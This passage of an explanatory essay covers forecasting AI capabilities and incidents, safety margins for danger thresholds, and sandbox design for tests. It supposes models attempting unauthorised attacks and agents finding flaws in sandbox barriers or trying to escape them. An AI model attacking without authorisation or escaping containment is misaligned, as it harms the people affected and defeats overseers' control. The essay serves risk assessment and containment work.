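Cotra publishes dated predictions each year, and AI Digest, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute collect other people's. Developers' predictions tend to be harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with making a prediction about powerful AI at all, but argues that the prediction would have been better with more precise terms and intermediate milestones. Without milestones, outsiders can check little before the final date.

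A prediction should also come before the developer has access to the model. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities after building it, and Anthropic predicted better exploits when it was already using Mythos Preview. Both companies could record their predictions before training ends, have outside evaluators hold them sealed, and publish them with the results. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators a place inside the company, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish's promise of a report on Anthropic's pace of progress. That report could include forecasts for the following year.

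Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one participant named a clear upward bend in METR's trend as a reason to expect much earlier dates. The RAND review proposes similar triggers for governments, such as agents completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. To use the second trigger, a government would still have to decide how to measure the automated share and who should measure it.

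Forecasts of incidents need one probability for conduct and another for ability:

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Suppose a model attempts an unauthorised attack in 4% of runs and succeeds in 50% of those attempts. Its successor makes an attempt in only 2% of runs but succeeds in 90% of them. The rate of successful attacks hardly changes, from 2% to 1.8%, although the new model is better behaved and much more capable. In its May 2026 risk report, METR judged agents' ability and motive separately but gave no probabilities. AISI's published rates for Astra and Sol combine ability and motive.

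Forecasters can also publish separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, as Pimpale and colleagues did. Even their high forecast was too low for Cybench, so forecasters should not treat a high-elicitation forecast as a ceiling. Forecasts are more useful when they include the assumed token budget.

### Safety margins and test environments

A developer that waits until a test shows a dangerous ability may act too late. It can set a lower trigger, with a margin for progress between tests and for abilities the test fails to bring out. Suppose a company considers a 40-hour horizon on security tasks dangerous. It tests its models every three months, and the horizon doubles every four, so the horizon can grow 1.7-fold between tests. If a test might also show only half of the true horizon, the company should add protections at

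40 / (1.7 × 2) ≈ 12 hours

If the horizon doubled only every eight months, the trigger would be about 15 hours. But if the test understated the horizon sevenfold, as AISI's smaller token budget did, the trigger would fall to a little over 3 hours. In this example, poor elicitation changes the trigger much more than the choice of trend does. But too large a margin restricts models that are still safe and useful.

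OpenAI applied an unquantified margin when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High before it had proof. It was less cautious with its test environments, since its July tests relied on a shared package service to keep agents off the internet.

Designers building a test environment for the upper end of the forecast would assume that agents may find a flaw in any single barrier and pass on what they found. They would add a second barrier with different weaknesses, keep real login details out of reach, and watch both barriers for failures during tests. They would also reconsider the design whenever a new model exceeded the forecast it was based on.

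METR's longer tasks and AISI's planned ranges with active defenders should make it easier to see how much a strong model can do, but they don't contain the model. A developer that adopts these harder tests needs to strengthen the sandbox at the same time, because they give a capable agent more incentive to try to escape.
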